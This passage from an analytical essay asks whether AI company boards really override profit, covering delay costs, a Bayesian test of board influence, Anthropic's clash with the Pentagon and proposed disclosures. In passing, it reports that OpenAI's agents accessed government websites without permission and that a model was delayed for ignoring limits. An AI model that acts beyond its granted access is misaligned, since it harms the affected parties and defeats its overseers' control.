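| Did the directors and rules survive? | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No, three of the four directors lost their seats | Yes, for many years | No |
| Can an outsider check? | Only through testimony | No | Mostly, through testimony | Only through the board's lawsuit | Mostly, through court records |

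No decision meets all six conditions. Outsiders know most about the two that failed, partly because a board's defeat leads to resignations, lawsuits and witnesses, which reveal more than the delayed launch that follows a quiet win.

The SSC's delays may still have been real overrides. But if both came before the October 2025 restructuring, they would be weak evidence of how the committee behaves under the current structure.

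For Mythos, the missing evidence is the release plan that executives had in mind before the trustees became involved, which Anthropic has not published.

### What a four-week delay costs

Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of what a delay might cost a leading developer. Mowshowitz puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.29 billion a week. If a new model would add 10% to sales and the board held it back for four weeks, the company would forgo about $0.5 billion in revenue ($1.29 billion × 10% × 4).

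The loss of profit would be smaller than the loss of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 11%, so if the extra sales earned the same margin, four weeks would cost about $57 million in profit. The loss might well be higher, because the company has already paid to train the model. Some customers would also buy later. If the company eventually made 60% of the missing sales, its lasting loss of revenue would be about $0.2 billion.

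Abandoning a product line that already brings in 10% of sales would cost $1.7 billion a quarter, or $6.7 billion a year. That is 13 times the cost of the four-week delay, and the loss would recur the next year. The company would also have to turn away existing customers, many of whom would not return.

Cheap delays are weak evidence of an override because directors who cared only about profit would often vote for them too. Suppose four more weeks of testing would delay $0.5 billion in sales but lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If such an accident would cut the company's value by $60 billion, the tests would save $0.6 billion on average, more than the delayed sales. Giving up the product line would mean losing about $6.5 billion in sales a year. Even if all of that were profit, directors would need to believe the product carried about an 11% chance of such an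 accident each year to justify dropping it on financial grounds. A board that drops it when it believes the risk is much lower is probably acting for someone other than the stockholders.

The length of a delay is a poor guide to its cost, however. If a rival launched a similar model during those four weeks, and customers accounting for 3% of Anthropic's sales switched and stayed away for a year, the company would lose another $2 billion. Someone assessing a delay therefore needs to know both how long it lasted and what competitors were about to release.

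### The silent board

A board can influence a company for years without vetoing anything. If executives know that the directors would never approve a romantic chatbot for teenagers, they won't build one. A record without vetoes therefore doesn't show whether a board has this kind of influence or approves whatever it receives.

The Ben & Jerry's board is the best example of how outsiders can misjudge a board's power. In 2015, the directors were still settling their disputes with Unilever in private, so an outsider might have concluded that the board had no influence, although by its own account it had already saved a factory.

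When executives change a plan because they expect the board to object, they leave evidence. They write early drafts that they later cut back, and they email each other about what the board will accept. A finance team may have forecast the revenue from a product that never reached the board. Testers may start running an extra evaluation before every launch because a committee once asked for it, and the SSC's requests for more data may have had this effect. Comparing a company with its rivals can also help, but a developer may have stayed out of a market simply because it expected to lose money there.

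A short calculation shows how much such traces could matter. Suppose an observer initially thinks a board is equally likely to be strong (it would block a profitable release for the public's sake) or weak (it would approve almost anything). The observer then looks at the strongest action the board has taken in three years. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the observer finds | Probability if the board is strong | Probability if the board is weak | Resulting chance that it is strong |
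|---|---|---|---|
| No veto, but records show that executives dropped a profitable plan because of the board | 20% | 7% | 74% |
| No veto, and a full search finds no such records | 20% | 63% | 24% |
| One short, cheap delay | 45% | 29% | 61% |
| One abandoned product line | 15% | 1% | 94% |

The last column divides the probability for a strong board by the sum of the two probabilities, so the first row is 20 ÷ (20 + 7). Before anyone searches the records, the absence of a veto has a probability of 40% for a strong board and 70% for a weak one, so it lowers the chance that the board is strong from 50% to 36%. Searching the records moves that chance much further from 50%, to 74% or 24%. A cheap delay, the only kind of event that an AI company is likely to announce, raises it to just 61%.

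The result for dropped plans holds only if executives did not write their emails with a reviewer in mind. Executives under a weak board who expected a review might fill their emails with respectful remarks about the directors. If half of the silent, weak boards had such emails on file, the 7% in the first row would become 35%, and finding the emails would leave the chance at 36%, the same as after silence alone. A reviewer should therefore look first at budgets and sales forecasts, which people prepare for other reasons and are less likely to embellish.

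### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon at considerable financial risk. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following dates from a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

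Hegseth responded on March 3 by formally declaring Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work alone might be at risk. He added that the total could reach "multiple billions" if other customers left because of the government's actions, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

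The eventual cost is harder to establish. Anthropic wanted the court to block the government, so it had reason to stress the worst case. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that downloads of Claude increased, so the refusal also won the company some customers. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in a little over a day, although the company was much smaller in February. The executives still accepted the risk of losing far more than the contract.

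Anthropic also stood by its refusal and went to court. Investors did not rally behind the company, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, but they did not reverse the decision either. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the government's two designations unlawful. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

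There is no sign that the board made the decision. Amodei explained it publicly and wrote that the two uses "have never been included in our contracts", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic has not described a vote by the directors or a request from the Trust. The Trust's appointees did not form a majority until April, so the trustees could not have forced the refusal through their directors alone. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will sometimes put a principle before a contract, but it is no evidence that the directors could make them do so. That would require Amodei to have favoured signing and the board to have stopped him.

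OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same difficulty. The company announced the delay on September 28, 2026, citing concerns among its own researchers. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. The article does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so management could have delayed this one without the committee.

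OpenAI also had business reasons to wait. It had just disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing the model that week, when it was known for ignoring limits, might have cost OpenAI more than it earned. The SSC may have pressed for the delay in private, but the public evidence does not show that it overrode profit.

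### When a rival takes the business

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's fell apart, according to Deseret News (2026). Fried and Reiter warn that rivals will take up the business a company abandons, and their warning applies even when both companies have a public mission.

An override can therefore meet every condition in the test and still protect almost nobody. Suppose a developer supplies 30% of the market for a dangerous service, and its board makes it withdraw the service. If rivals take over nine-tenths of its customers, total use falls by only 3%. The developer loses all its revenue from the service, and the customers who switched may have a less careful supplier.

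A refusal can influence the terms on which rivals sell. OpenAI says its agreement keeps Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, against using AI for high-stakes decisions. Before the deadline, Altman had publicly suggested that most of the industry shared Anthropic's limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google had warned in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Employees can more easily demand a limit from their own company once a competitor has accepted a loss to keep it.

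This reply depends on contract wording that outsiders have not been able to compare. If OpenAI's contract limits bind the Pentagon as firmly as Anthropic's would have, Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a standard. If OpenAI's limits only prohibit what is already illegal, the Pentagon got much of what it wanted from another supplier.

A better reply to the argument from competition is that rivals need time to copy a capability that only one developer has, even though they can take over a chatbot contract within days. If a company is six months ahead in finding software vulnerabilities, withholding its model gives defenders up to six months to repair their systems, even if every competitor later releases an equivalent. The argument is therefore weakest for the most advanced models, which these boards exist to control, and strongest for products that several companies can already supply.

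If every developer uses competition as a reason to go ahead, all of them will release models that none would have released without competitors. A board can respond by making its decision conditional, for example by postponing a risky kind of training for as long as two named competitors do the same. That would fit Anthropic's current policy better than a unilateral pause, and it would give outsiders something definite to check.

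The government, as well as competitors, can make a refusal expensive. Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Directors at other companies will have noticed, and some may now approve a contract they would once have turned down.

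### What companies could disclose

Companies could remove most of the doubt about their boards without publishing anything useful to an attacker. These disclosures would help most:

- **Interventions:** for each delay, restriction or refusal, the date the board or committee first heard of the matter, the date it decided, how long the measure lasted, and what executives had recommended.
- **Cost:** the revenue forecast that management had prepared before the decision, in broad bands such as under $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, and above $1 billion.
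- **Withdrawn plans:** the number of proposals that executives dropped or changed after the board asked questions, with an auditor's check of a sample.
- **Conflicts of duty:** the occasions on which OpenAI's dual directors found that their two roles pulled in different directions, and what they decided. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include these in its annual report.
- **OpenAI's safety committee:** the contract behind the SSC's approval right, the dates of its two delays, and whether it had a part in the Pentagon agreement or the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.
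- **Anthropic's board and Trust:** the decisions that executives must bring to the directors, the plan for Mythos before the trustees saw it, and any vote on the Pentagon's terms.
- **Aftermath:** every change to the body's members, pay, staff or rules in the two years after an intervention.

Directors might object, with some reason, that they would speak less freely if they expected their discussions to be published, and that lawyers would make the minutes even blander. A company could instead give an independent reviewer the original records and publish only the reviewer's finding on each of the six conditions, a year after the decision. The reviewer would need to choose which decisions to examine, because the company would choose those that made it look best.
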